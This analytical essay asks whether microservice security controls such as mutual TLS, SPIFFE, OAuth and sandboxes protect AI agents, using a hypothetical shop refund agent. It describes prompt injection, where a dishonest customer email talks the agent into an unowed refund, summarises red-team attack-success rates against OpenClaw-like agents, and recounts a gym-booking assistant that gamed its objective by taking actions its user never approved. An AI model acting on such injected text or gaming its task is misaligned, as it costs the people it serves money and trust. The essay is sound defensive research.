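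The argument is persuasive about what controls miss, but it makes conventional software sound safer than it is. Few real microservices hold exactly the permissions they need, and microservices do not always keep data separate from instructions. In SQL injection, an old and common attack, a database runs text from a web form as a command. Zhang and colleagues trace such mix-ups to the basic design of digital computers, which store code and data in the same memory. Forough and colleagues use a flaw called LeftoverLocals as their example of accumulated context. It allowed one customer of a shared graphics processor to reconstruct another's conversation with a language model from data left in memory. Failing to clear shared memory is also an old mistake, and it would expose a microservice's data in the same way.

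Shi and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that fixed permissions fail, but it proves less than they claim. Suppose a tool could inspect any agent in advance and report whether it would ever attempt a forbidden action. Give the tool an agent whose instructions are to simulate another program and to delete the system's files if, and only if, that program finishes. Anyone could then use the tool's answer to tell whether the program finishes. No general method can determine that for every program, so the tool can't exist. But a programmer could write the same instructions into a microservice, so the result doesn't distinguish agents from other software. The proof also doesn't show that a reference monitor would fail, because a monitor can refuse when the agent tries to delete the files, without having to predict the attempt. These objections don't apply to the example of the email permission,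 since a monitor that allows the agent to read email will allow both uses.

The replacement proposed by Shi and colleagues would also need evidence. It would permit an action only when trust in the agent's current information and intentions, divided by the risk of the action, exceeds a threshold. A person would decide borderline cases. Someone has to estimate that trust numerically, and a poor estimate would make the formula no safer than a fixed permission.

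In *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) try to reuse microservice safeguards while addressing the objection to them. They place a proxy beside each agent, much as a service mesh does for microservices, and have it allow, redact or refuse every message. Fixed rules in the proxy can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service, but not from telling an approved one too much, such as by passing a user's medical details to a restaurant-booking site. To prevent that, they add rules about context, which specify who may send what kind of information to whom, about whom and on what terms. They want to turn as many of these rules as possible into fixed checks, but their design also allows for models that evaluate meaning. Those models could make the kind of mistakes that led the systems-security researchers to keep models out of the trusted parts.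 Tran and colleagues offer the architecture as a reference design for further research.

### Judging each claim separately

Both sides agree that a language model can't be trusted to separate instructions from data, and that a stolen password matters no less because an agent was using it. This agreement makes the general question of whether old guidance applies to agents look badly posed, since the same control can support one claim about an agent but not another.

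An engineer might claim that a sandbox would prevent the shop's customer-service agent from sending order records to an unknown server if the agent were hijacked. This claim assumes that the sandbox blocks every route out, including shared services like those that defeated OpenAI's isolation. The engineer can check those routes without predicting what the model will do. The engineer might also claim that the sandbox makes it safe to let the agent issue refunds. But the sandbox doesn't stop mistaken refunds, because the agent issues them through a tool the shop has given it. Experience with sandboxes is therefore good evidence for the claim about order records but almost none for the claim about refunds.

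NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation left room for answers of this kind in its January 2026 *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, which listed the promise and possible gaps of existing cybersecurity approaches for agents among its topics. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents widely agreed that agents bring novel threats. That agreement doesn't settle whether an existing control works, since it may stop a new threat or fail to stop an old one.

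Although Forough and colleagues argue for differences, they show how to sort evidence in this way. Their subject is confidential computing, which uses special hardware to hide a program's data even from the cloud company that operates the machine. Much of the research concerns models that answer a single question. They call a system "directly agentic" only if it protects actual tool use, workflows, lasting memory or coordination between agents, and otherwise label it "partially transferable". Of the seven systems they compare in detail, four protect the confidentiality of a model's inputs at least partly, but only two protect the integrity of tool calls. They also say that the hardware can't stop an agent from following an attacker's instructions, and will keep that agent's data hidden from the cloud company as it does so.

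Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, used the resemblance between an agent and a computer system as a "motivating analogy" for deciding what to test. They tested OpenClaw, an agent that runs continuously on the user's own computer, and two related platforms. They looked for protections that ordinary computers have and these agents lack, and wrote 406 attack tasks to target those gaps. They planted marked credentials in each test system and checked whether any appeared in nine kinds of output, such as messages and logs. Across the three platforms and five language models, between 20% and 70% of attacks succeeded.

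One of the platforms, SeClaw, is a version of OpenClaw with additional defences. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the attack success rate fell from 70% on OpenClaw to 22% on SeClaw, partly because SeClaw lacks some of the features that attackers exploit. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the rate was already near 22% on OpenClaw and barely changed on SeClaw. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, SeClaw did worse than OpenClaw on two of the four types of attack. A company that measured the benefit with GPT-5.4 and assumed the same for Claude would have greatly overestimated it, even though the software and attacks were the same. If results can fail to carry over from one agent to another, a result from microservices needs at least as much checking before it is applied to agents.

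Other results favour the systems-security position. Malicious plugins, which are conventional code running inside the agent's own process, succeeded every time on the platforms without hardening, whichever model was in use, including the better-trained ones. Code signing and separate privileges are established remedies for this type of code. However, the study compares whole platforms, so it can't show how much each defence contributed. Niu and colleagues also derived the tasks from a chosen set of principles, so the tasks are unlikely to reveal attacks that those principles don't cover.

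Systems-security researchers have a good reply to demands to test everything, which is that tests cover only the attacks somebody thought to try. Engineers can check an explicit policy against a specification, and if they forbid more actions while everything else stays the same, whatever was already forbidden stays forbidden. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly call security a negative requirement, which nobody can establish without anticipating every threat. People who hold the claim-by-claim view can accept such arguments if someone has checked the assumptions, such as that no shared service lets an agent bypass the sandbox. They can also accept an organization installing an untested control as a precaution, but they object when it cites that control as proof that the agent is safe. Methods exist for wording such claims more carefully.

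### Where the views part

Supporters and critics of the old principles disagree first about how well those principles worked in their original setting. Zhang and colleagues say they have worked for the internet, the web and mobile apps. Smith (2012), who wrote a textbook on information security, found a more mixed record. Five of the eight principles were thriving, but three had largely fallen out of use. One of those three was complete mediation, which Smith calls "sensible but obsolete" because modern networks divide decisions among firewalls, spam filters and other products, none of which has enough information to decide alone. The systems-security position depends on complete mediation. Its supporters allow several checkpoints to share the work, as long as nothing gets past all of them, but Smith's account suggests that organisations have seldom achieved this. Saltzer and Schroeder themselves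 thought the principles "serve best as warnings".

The views also differ on identity. Saltzer and Schroeder say that complete mediation needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. A certificate can identify the agent that sent a refund request, but the request may have originated in a stranger's email. Supporters of a reference monitor can answer that the source matters less when the policy forbids the action anyway. Forough and colleagues point out that when the policy allows an action, no standard mechanism proves that the agent stayed within what the user authorised.

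On input checks, the systems-security researchers hope for a provable separation of instructions and data, like the one that protects databases. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" instead. On containment, neither side has established how much of the harm agents do comes from forbidden actions, which a sandbox can stop, and how much comes from permitted ones.

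The borrowed controls may differ most from their originals in how they handle failure. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred mechanisms that grant permission explicitly, because a mistake in one tends to refuse access and somebody soon complains. A mistake in a mechanism that works by exclusion tends to allow access, and may go unnoticed in normal use. A circuit breaker works by exclusion, since it lets every request through until something trips it.

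## How much evidence the microservices guidance had in its own field

Few people have measured whether the older controls protected microservices, though much of the debate over agents assumes they did. Citing the guidance can't give a safeguard for agents more support than the guidance already had for microservices.

### Proof, experience and measured outcomes

Security advice can rest on proof, engineering experience or measured outcomes. A proof shows that a conclusion must hold if certain assumptions do. For example, it can show that anyone who breaks a particular encryption scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. A simpler deduction is that a stolen certificate is useless once it expires, provided that every service checks the date. Engineering experience is what people learn from building and repairing systems, such as how one overloaded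 server brings down the next. Measuring outcomes means comparing the harm, such as breaches, outages or lost money, in organisations with and without a given control.

One kind of evidence can't replace another. A company might have a proof that outsiders can't read its internal traffic and still not know whether similar companies ever lose money because outsiders read theirs.

### What supports the SP 800-204 series

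NIST says the purpose of SP 800-204 is to analyse the options for each security feature and develop strategies against threats specific to microservices. This is design reasoning, in which an engineer lists the threats and available components and works out which component would counter each threat. It doesn't require data on how the components have performed.

In SP 800-204A, Chandramouli and Butcher also give reasons for most of their 29 recommendations (numbered only to 28, because two share a number) but measurements for none. For instance, they prefer one proxy per copy of a service to one per machine because a shared proxy may let one service gain another's privileges or slow the other down. Ten of their 15 references are blog posts or similar web articles. The others are SP 800-204 itself, an analyst's report, a book chapter and the websites of two monitoring tools.

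| Recommendation in SP 800-204A | Reason given | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual TLS between proxies | Encrypts traffic and proves both identities | Proof under assumptions, though they cite none |
| Certificates that last hours | A thief can use a stolen one only until it expires | Deduction from how certificates work |
| A limit on which services a proxy can reach | A certificate identifies a caller but doesn't establish what it may call | Deduction, if no traffic bypasses the proxy |
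| Circuit breakers | Small failures can grow into large ones | Engineering experience, no source |
| Rate limits | The service stays available to all clients | Engineering experience, no source |
| Logs of irregular requests | Engineers can detect common attacks | Engineering experience, no source |

Butcher works for Tetrate, a company that sells service-mesh software. Tetrate's *NIST SP 800-204 Series Requirements Guide* pairs NIST's recommendations with notes on how the company's main product implements them. The advice may still be right, since the people who build service meshes know most about them. Chandramouli and Butcher also acknowledge that each extra proxy gives attackers another target and may slow traffic down. But they don't measure whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, and Butcher's job at a vendor gives readers more reason to want that measurement.

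Chandramouli and Butcher's advice on logs draws on sound experience with microservices, but it can mislead the owner of an agent. They write that logging successful requests "tends to be of little value when metrics are available". The metrics they require are the number of requests, the number of failures and the response times. This is sensible for finding a broken microservice. But if the shop's agent makes forty mistaken refunds, the mesh counts them as successful requests and may keep no other record of them. Chandramouli and Butcher also suggest recording a baseline for the normal outcomes of business decisions. This could expose a sudden jump in refunds, but if the agent had made mistaken refunds at a steady rate since its first day, they would be part of the baseline.

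### What researchers tested

Hannousse and Yahiouche (2020), in *Securing Microservices and Microservice Architectures*, reviewed the research available shortly before SP 800-204A came out. They searched five academic libraries in December 2019, got 1,067 results, and ended up with 46 peer-reviewed studies, most of which proposed a defence. They then counted how often researchers had used each method to evaluate their proposals.

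Eighteen of the 46 studies measured performance, such as delay or memory use, and twelve used case studies to show that a design was feasible. One used formal verification. Three used simulation, but only one of them simulated attacks. Four more relied on manual testing, which can include emulated attacks. Two offered no validation beyond an argument that the solution was good enough. Performance measurements don't show whether a defence stops attackers, and none of the twelve categories of evaluation is a count of breaches in working systems.

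Coverage of particular controls is thin. Three studies used TLS, one used short-lived tokens and one used least privilege. The list of mechanisms doesn't include circuit breakers or rate limits, perhaps because engineers usually treat them as reliability measures and Hannousse and Yahiouche searched for studies of security. The smallest group of studies, 13%, dealt solely with attacks from inside the system, while 63% dealt solely with attacks from outside. The studies of inside attacks are the closest to the case of a hijacked agent, which acts from inside with valid credentials.

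For *An Empirical Study of Security Practices for Microservices Systems* (2021), Rezaei Nasab, Shahin and colleagues read 861 discussions and documents on microservices security, from ten open-source projects and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, and extracted 28 practices that practitioners recommend. They then asked 74 practitioners how useful each one was. About three in ten of the 74 had no experience of securing microservices, or less than a year. The most popular practice, which 96% rated useful, was to give a large system an API gateway, a single entry point that checks requests before passing them on.

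Some of the other ratings are hard to reconcile. Fifty-five of the 74 thought it useful for every microservice to enforce its own security, and 39 thought it useful to skip this when a gateway protects the entry point, so at least 20 must have approved of both. They may have had different systems in mind, and Rezaei Nasab and colleagues tell practitioners to consider their own context. Even so, more than half approved of a shortcut that conflicts with SP 800-204A, in which Chandramouli and Butcher tell engineers to treat every microservice as untrustworthy. The survey doesn't show who is right, because nobody compared how often attackers broke into each type of system.

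### Evidence from breaches and insurance claims

Woods and Seymour (2024), in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, found 18 studies that linked security controls to harm from real attackers. The studies covered organisations in general, not microservices. Eleven came from industry and seven from universities, and none was a randomised trial.

Reducing the number of places an attacker can reach and installing security patches quickly ranked as the most effective measures. In a study by the insurance broker Marsh, firms that hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to file a claim. The next highest figure was 2.92, for privileged access management, or tight control over powerful accounts. This is probably the nearest thing to outcome evidence for least privilege, although Woods and Seymour consider the description too general to support strong recommendations. IBM compared 26 factors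 and found the largest reduction in the cost of a data breach among firms that built security into software development. That approach, DevSecOps, is the subject of Chandramouli's SP 800-204C, so at least one volume of the series has some measured support, though only from a correlation.

Woods and Seymour report nothing on service meshes or circuit breakers. Individual details of an organisation's configuration of TLS and similar protocols predicted little. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network, and adding tens of security indicators explained only another 3%. But these studies mostly used scans from outside, which can't detect traffic between microservices, so the lack of a result for mutual TLS inside a network is not evidence that it fails.

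The measured benefit of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, varies greatly with the setting. Microsoft found that it reduced the risk of compromise for individual accounts by 99%, while Marsh found it the least effective of eleven controls for whole organisations. Woods and Seymour suggest that firms may have introduced it inconsistently, or that Marsh's larger clients faced more capable attackers. They conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has one. A checklist that copies only the names of controls therefore omits the more important information, which is how to implement them.

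Woods and Seymour both work at Coalition, an insurer whose study is one of the 18. They discuss how commercial data can introduce bias, and point out that their results favour routine maintenance over commercial products.

### Claims that no observation can refute

The wording of security advice also makes measurement difficult. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no observation can refute the claim that a control is necessary. Suppose someone tells the shop it can't be secure without mutual TLS. To disprove this, the shop would have to find a system that is secure without it. But a system is secure only if no harm will come to it in the future, which nobody can observe. A shop that has run for ten years without mutual TLS and without a breach may have been lucky. Herley has used a six-character, lower-case password at a large online retailer for fifteen years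 without incident, and that doesn't refute the advice to use a longer one either.

A claim that a control is *sufficient* is easier to test, because one successful attack refutes it. So each new attack is a reason to add a control, but no observation is a reason to remove one, and people who must drop some controls have no way to rank them.

Even the milder claim that a control "improves security" can't be disproved if its supporters can explain away every study that finds no effect. They can say that the control helps only in rare circumstances, as lifeboats help only when a ship sinks, or that attackers may have found an easier way in. They can also say that the study was too small. If an attack strikes one user in a million each year, a study would have to follow millions of users for several years to detect a difference. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which finding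 no difference would count against the control.

Circuit breakers are easy to test. They are supposed to keep the rest of an application working when one copy of a service fails, and engineers can check this by using a service mesh to inject faults. Mutual TLS is harder to test because the relevant condition is an attacker who already has a foothold in the internal network, and engineers can't control when a real attack happens.

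Herley's argument applies only to predictions without a deadline, so "a company without mutual TLS will suffer a breach within two years" could be refuted. It also leaves room for claims about measured improvement, like those that Woods and Seymour collected. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop as mathematical theorems do, through revision after each counterexample. This suits claims that a set of controls is sufficient, but a counterexample can't show that a company has one control too many.

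### Whether a proof needs a trial

A defender of the older guidance can reply that some of it is deductive and so needs no trial to confirm it. *The HACMS program* describes a case that supports this reply. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and its developers proved that much of it translates correctly. John Regehr, a programming-language researcher, tested CompCert and other compilers with randomly generated programs and reported 325 bugs in all. The bugs in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware, both of which the proof had assumed to be correct. Testing that used about six years of processor time found no mistranslation in the verified part.

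Herley and van Oorschot, in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* (2017), accept that proofs can rule out important classes of attack. They object to describing "provable security" as a property of a real system, because a proof covers only a mathematical model, and only observation can show whether the model fits the system. One of their examples is SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Researchers had proved a variant of SSH secure, but others then recovered small amounts of encrypted text by sending fragments of encrypted data and watching how the receiving computer reacted to errors. The proof was valid, but its model ignored differences in how real programs report errors.

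NIST has met the same problem in cryptography. Its *Status Report on the First Round* of the competition for a new encryption standard discusses DFC, a candidate whose designers had proved it secure against some attacks under a particular model. Other researchers then attacked reduced versions of DFC with methods outside that model. The designers conceded that provable security "is not a panacea outside its domain of applicability".

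So the reply is correct as long as the assumptions hold. The mathematics of TLS doesn't need to be redone when the program at one end of the connection is an agent, but someone does have to check that the agent can't reveal its private key, that the software follows the protocol, and that encryption or proof of identity can prevent the feared harm.

### Forty years of password rules

The history of password rules shows how long organisations can follow a plausible assumption without testing it. In the late 1970s, Morris and Thompson observed that users were choosing English words as passwords. They recommended including capital letters, digits and special characters, and expected the resulting passwords to be close to random strings. Herley and van Oorschot recount that this became a common requirement, partly because of a NIST standard. NIST's 2006 guideline listed assumptions under which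 some of these measures become necessary, but Herley notes that NIST made clear it had no empirical support for them.

Morris and Thompson's other main recommendation was to store each password only as a salted hash, a scrambled form from which it is hard to recover the original. This protects users if someone steals the file, but it also stops the organisation from seeing what its users choose. That made the assumption difficult to check, so for decades administrators could enforce the composition rule without finding out whether it worked. Later studies found that the rule didn't have the predicted effect. People like simple passwords and are good at getting round rules with choices like "Password1!", which contains every required type of character.

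Organisations made passwords expire on the assumption that a thief who knew an old password wouldn't know the next one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), using more than 7,700 accounts, and found that an attacker could often work out the new password from the old one. NIST changed its advice in June 2017, telling organisations in SP 800-63B not to impose composition rules or routine password changes.

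The old password rules were a reasonable guess in 1978. They lasted because a weak password that met the rule looked exactly like a strong one, and because each new rule seemed to add little work for users, though together the rules added a great deal. Herley cites a calculation that someone who followed the advice to use a different random password for each of 100 accounts would have to remember 4,525 random bits, which is like memorising the first 1,362 decimal places of π.

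### What a borrower can inherit

The proofs behind mutual TLS's encryption also apply when it is used for an AI agent, provided their assumptions hold. Circuit breakers and rate limits are backed by engineers' experience with crashes and overload, which is useful wherever an agent calls a tool that can crash or overload. But there is no measured reduction in microservice breaches for any of these controls. Calling them "proven" in an agent guide goes further than NIST did.

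Researchers could improve this evidence without studying any agents. A company with many separate applications could introduce mutual TLS in a randomly chosen half of them, give hired testers a foothold inside the network, and count how often they reach customer records in each half. The study would lack the realism that Woods and Seymour ask for, because hired testers are not real attackers, but a single company has too few breaches to compare the halves that way. Insurers see far more breaches, and could ask their customers about internal controls that no outside scan can detect. Either study would give an agent's owner an estimate of how well a control works, and a description of the systems studied, which the owner could compare with their own.

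## Whether verifying an agent's identity shows that its request is legitimate

The older guidance on verifying identity should be the easiest to apply to agents, because the proofs behind mutual TLS also hold for agents if their assumptions are met. When the shop's payment service receives a request for £50, it can verify who sent it, whether the sender is a microservice or an agent. But services also treat a verified identity as a reason to carry out the request, and whether that is justified depends on how the sender decides what to request.

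### What the checks prove

Suppose the refund tool runs as a separate service, and the application containing the shop's agent has to connect to it. In a well-run shop, the following happens.

1. The application gets an identity. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is a standard for naming running programs, which engineers call workloads. SPIRE, software that implements the standard, examines the program from outside, checking for instance which machine it runs on, which account started it and which packaged copy of the code it came from. If the answers match an entry that an administrator has registered, SPIRE issues a certificate in the program's name, usually for an hour or so.
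2. The application and the refund service open a mutual TLS connection. They agree on temporary keys, then each sends its certificate and signs a record of the exchange with its private key. Someone who has copied the certificate but not the private key can't produce that signature. The temporary keys encrypt the messages and expose any alteration.
3. The application presents an OAuth token. An authorisation server that the refund service trusts has signed this token, which lists the service it is for, what the holder may do and when it expires. Here it permits the holder to issue refunds.
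4. The refund service checks the token's signature, recipient, permission and expiry date, and pays.

A thief who steals a bearer token can use it without any other credential. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, therefore recommends methods such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a private key so that the thief needs both. With that addition, the refund service can verify which program is calling, that nobody altered the request in transit, and that the shop authorized the program to issue refunds.

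The identity belongs to the application, not the model inside it. The model has no private key, and the shop should not give it one, because a key that appears in the model's text could end up in a reply to a customer.

### From a genuine caller to an intended request

When the caller is the refund microservice, the payment service can infer more than these checks prove. The reasoning runs roughly as follows.

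- The request came from a program with the refund microservice's identity.
- That program runs the code that the shop's developers reviewed.
- The code requests a payment only after four checks, including one that the carrier recorded a loss.
- Therefore all four checks succeeded, and the shop intended to pay.

The caller's identity indicates which code it is running, so the payment service needn't repeat the four checks. This inference can fail if a developer left out a check or if an attacker takes over the running program and uses its certificate. It is usually reliable, though, and becomes more so each time someone fixes a bug.

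For the agent, the third step is false. Developers have reviewed the application's code, and SPIRE can confirm that the right version is running, but that code forwards whatever refund request the model writes after reading an email. Suppose two customers write on the same morning to say their parcels never arrived. The first is telling the truth, while the second received the parcel but persuades the model otherwise.

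| Check | Lost parcel | Parcel that arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Is the certificate genuine and current? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the program match its registered entry? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the message arrive unaltered? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the token permit refunds? | Yes | Yes |
| Has the carrier recorded a loss? | Yes | No |

Only the carrier's record distinguishes the two requests, and the refund tool doesn't consult it.

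An engineer could make the identity cover more of the agent, for example by adding a digital fingerprint of the model and the shop's standing instructions. This would reveal whether someone had swapped the model or edited the instructions, but it would not distinguish the two requests, because the same model with the same instructions produced both. To distinguish them, the fingerprint would have to include the email, which no reviewer had seen when the shop approved the agent.

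Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, similarly argues that the identity layer being built for agents on the web will let site owners learn who is making a request, but not whether to allow it. Some industry guidance is explicit about this boundary. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) covers identity and access control and leaves content safety to other documents. This division is sensible, provided that readers also consult those documents.

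### The confused deputy

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy described a program that misused its authority although the computer had identified it correctly. The program was a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had a licence to write files in a system directory so that it could record statistics about its use there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

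The operating system had correctly identified who was asking and what the compiler was allowed to do. Hardy concluded that the compiler worked for two parties, with some authority from each, and had no way to keep the two authorities apart. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. Users would have no capability for the billing file, so they couldn't pass one to the compiler.

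This remedy suits a compiler because its programmers know whose authority each operation should use. They can attach one authority to the line of code that writes the statistics and another to the line that writes the debugging output. An agent's code has no separate lines for the shop's requests and the customer's, because the model receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as one text. Tymshare's user could choose only the file, whereas an email can also influence which tool the agent calls and how often. The sender of an email may not have an account with the shop.

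According to Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, an agent may also act for several principals (the people or organisations whose authority it uses) within a single task. If it reads one colleague's message, checks another's calendar and spends a third's budget, a certificate that identifies the agent doesn't show whose wishes led to the purchase.

Capabilities could still help the shop. When a customer logs in, the shop could give the agent a capability to refund only that customer's orders, valid for the length of the conversation. A customer could then no longer get a refund on a stranger's order, but could still lie about their own parcel. The agent could also make a mistake without being tricked, for example by misreading an honest email.

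### NIST's plan to reuse identity standards

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) sets out NIST's starting position. It is a concept paper from the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. It proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents and lists the candidate standards.

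| Standard | Proposed use for agents |
|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connecting agents to tools, with OAuth and OpenID Connect for access |
| OAuth 2.0 and 2.1 | Granting an agent limited rights through tokens |
| OpenID Connect | Passing on verified information about who has logged in |
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | Naming and authenticating the program that runs the agent |
| SCIM | Creating, updating and revoking agent identities across systems |
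| NGAC | Writing detailed access rules that can change as events occur |

The project would also apply NIST's guidelines on zero trust, digital identity and token protection. Its first phase covers agents used inside an organisation, where the organisation can control both the agent and the systems it uses. Booth and colleagues exclude agents from untrusted outside sources and leave public-facing agents, such as the shop's, for a possible later phase.

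The agency also asks the public many questions, including how agents' architectures differ from those of microservices, how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, and how an agent might convey the intent of its actions. It therefore doesn't regard it as settled that guidance for microservices applies to agents.

Intent is the hardest question for a design based on identity. The agent could attach a signed statement of purpose to its request, such as "refund for a lost parcel". But if the model writes the statement after reading a false email, the statement will be false too, and the signature will show only which program sent it. A more reliable statement would have to come from someone with authority over the money, before the model read anything from a stranger.

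Booth and colleagues also want to track where an agent's prompts and data came from and use that record in access decisions. The record wouldn't distinguish the two refunds in the earlier table, since both requests followed a customer's email. But it could give the shop a reason to consult the carrier before paying either.

### What NIST has said since

The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a notice for a conference talk. NIST drew the topics of its August post from those comments and other discussions with the industry. The post warns against five habits: sharing people's passwords with agents, giving agents keys that last for months, granting overly broad access, running agents under a user's own account, and relying too heavily on human approval. NIST acknowledges that most of these are old mistakes,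 and argues that solutions to the new problems will be based on practices that identity specialists have developed over decades.

NIST also says that the standards "will need to evolve". It points to work on tokens that describe a particular transaction instead of a broad permission, and on tokens that carry the original authorisation through a chain of people and agents and narrow it at each step. Agents that act for consumers pose a harder problem, because a company may be unable to tell them from their users, and work on credentials for these agents is at an early stage.

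In its warning about human approval, NIST compares agents that ask too often with attackers who flood a person's phone with login prompts until the person accepts one. When people have learned to click "allow" without reading, a record of their approvals doesn't show that they wanted what they approved, so it doesn't supply the evidence of intent that a certificate lacks.

Several commenters think the existing standards need more than small changes. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) argues that OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and SCIM don't fully handle chains of delegation, in which a person authorises one agent and that agent authorises another. SpruceID sells a technology it proposes for this purpose, but NIST's own list of emerging standards also includes attempts to fill the gap. In reply to a separate NIST request, the OpenID Foundation (2026), the standards body behind OpenID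 Connect, described agents as expecting detailed answers from identity infrastructure that is still maturing. A reader who commented under NIST's August post went further, arguing that even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid, the operator can lose track of whether the agent is still doing what someone authorised.

On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) followed on 27 October as the second post in the blog series. NIST had said it would explain the principles behind durable designs for agents.

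NIST has not reported a demonstration. In November 2026, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST now writes SI, for "super intelligence", instead of AI) offered a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources. It still called the project potential and said a draft description would follow. The eventual guide would explain how to build a working example from commercial products. That would be useful to engineers, but a system whose certificates and tokens all work as intended can still pay refunds that the shop doesn't owe, so the demonstration would have to count those refunds separately.

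### Why agents should have their own identities

Reusing these standards is worthwhile even if they never stop a mistaken refund. Suppose the shop's agent logs in with a support employee's account. If it mistakenly refunds £50 each to forty customers whose parcels are safe, the refunds appear in the log under the employee's name. The shop can't easily separate them from the employee's own refunds, and locking the account to stop the agent also stops the employee from working.

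If the agent has its own identity, the shop can list every refund it made, reverse the mistaken ones where possible, and withdraw its access without affecting anyone else. Short-lived credentials make it easier to withdraw access, because once the shop tells SPIRE to stop issuing certificates to the agent, the last one expires within about an hour. But a service that checks only a token's signature and expiry date will accept the token until it expires, even after the shop has decided to revoke it.

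SpruceID recommends giving an agent a lasting identity, so that its actions can be attributed to it, and separate permissions that last for one task or session. Pindrop, a fraud-detection company, wants records that link each of an agent's actions to the human decision that authorised it. For the shop, such a record might link a refund in June to a manager who approved the agent in March. The record would identify who is responsible for the agent, but the manager never saw the email and may not have wanted that refund.

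The case for separate identities needs little evidence about models, because revoking a credential works the same way whatever was using it. NIST says the loss and misuse of long-lived tokens have caused many serious security incidents, but it gives no figures.

### The gym booking

The Australian gym-booking incident shows that verifying an agent's identity doesn't always establish that its request is legitimate, even when nobody is attacking. The assistant got its user the classes by means the user hadn't explicitly approved, and GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) mentions no attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves an objective in a way that conflicts with the user's intention.

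GovTech Review doesn't say how the assistant gained access to the booking system, so it is unclear whether better authentication would have prevented the incident. If the assistant used its owner's normal login, every identity check would have passed, and the gym's log would have shown a member making the changes. A separate identity for the assistant would only have helped staff afterwards, to work out what happened and restore the other customer's place. If the assistant instead exploited a flaw in the software, better authentication might have stopped it. The Directorate's advice to companies that develop online services covers both possibilities, recommending vulnerability scanning and suitable authentication.

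On either account, the gym could have prevented some of the harm without knowing anything about the owner's intentions. Members presumably have no right to remove each other from waiting lists, so the booking system should refuse such a request whether it comes from a member or a member's assistant. It should also refuse bookings outside the permitted period. But if the assistant had cancelled one of its owner's classes to make room for another, the gym would have had no reason to refuse, even if the owner wanted both.

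### What transfers and what to test

Mutual TLS, SPIFFE and OAuth prove the same things about an agent as about a microservice if the agent's private key stays out of the model's reach, no other program or person shares its identity, and its tokens expire. An engineer can check these conditions before the shop switches the agent on. The inference that a genuine caller's request is intended doesn't carry over from microservices to agents, and no warning appears when it is wrong. Better identity records may even make the log of mistaken refunds more convincing to an auditor who doesn't also have the carrier's records.

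A shop could measure the difference with a thousand old emails for which the carrier's records show whether a refund was due, plus some dishonest ones written for the test. It would run them through the agent in three arrangements, using dummy payments:

- the agent shares an employee's login;
- the agent has its own certificate and short-lived tokens;
- the agent also needs a separate token for each refund, which the shop issues only after consulting the carrier.

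The shop would count the refunds it paid but didn't owe, and the owed refunds that the agent refused. It would also time how long an investigator took to find the agent's payments and stop the agent. The second arrangement should make the investigation faster but leave the number of mistaken refunds about the same. If that number fell substantially, verifying the agent's identity would be preventing more mistakes than expected from what it proves, and someone should find out why. The third arrangement should prevent most of the mistaken refunds for lost parcels. It would not help with goodwill refunds, because the carrier has no relevant record for them, so people would have to judge those one by one.

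## Whether input checks that stop SQL injection can stop prompt injection

If a valid certificate can't show why the agent asked for a refund, the shop might instead check the text the agent reads. Web developers largely solved a similar problem with text sent to databases, and their solution worked because of how databases handle commands.

### How SQL injection works and what stops it

Most business databases take commands in a language called SQL. Suppose the shop's staff can search for orders by surname, and a careless developer builds each command by pasting the surname between two quotation marks:

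`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = 'Smith'`

Inserting a surname directly into a database command works until someone searches for O'Brien. The database treats the apostrophe as a closing quotation mark, takes the surname to be "O", tries to interpret "Brien" as part of the command and returns an error. In SQL injection, an attacker chooses the text after the apostrophe so that the database runs a command the developer never wrote, such as one that lists every customer's orders.

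The developer could search each surname for suspicious characters, but would have to recognise every dangerous input and still accept O'Brien. A parameterised query, also called a prepared statement, avoids the problem. The program sends the command with a placeholder:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ?`

The database works out the structure of the command, receives the surname separately, and only compares it with the surnames on record. If someone types an SQL command into the search box, the database treats that text as a surname and finds no matching customer.

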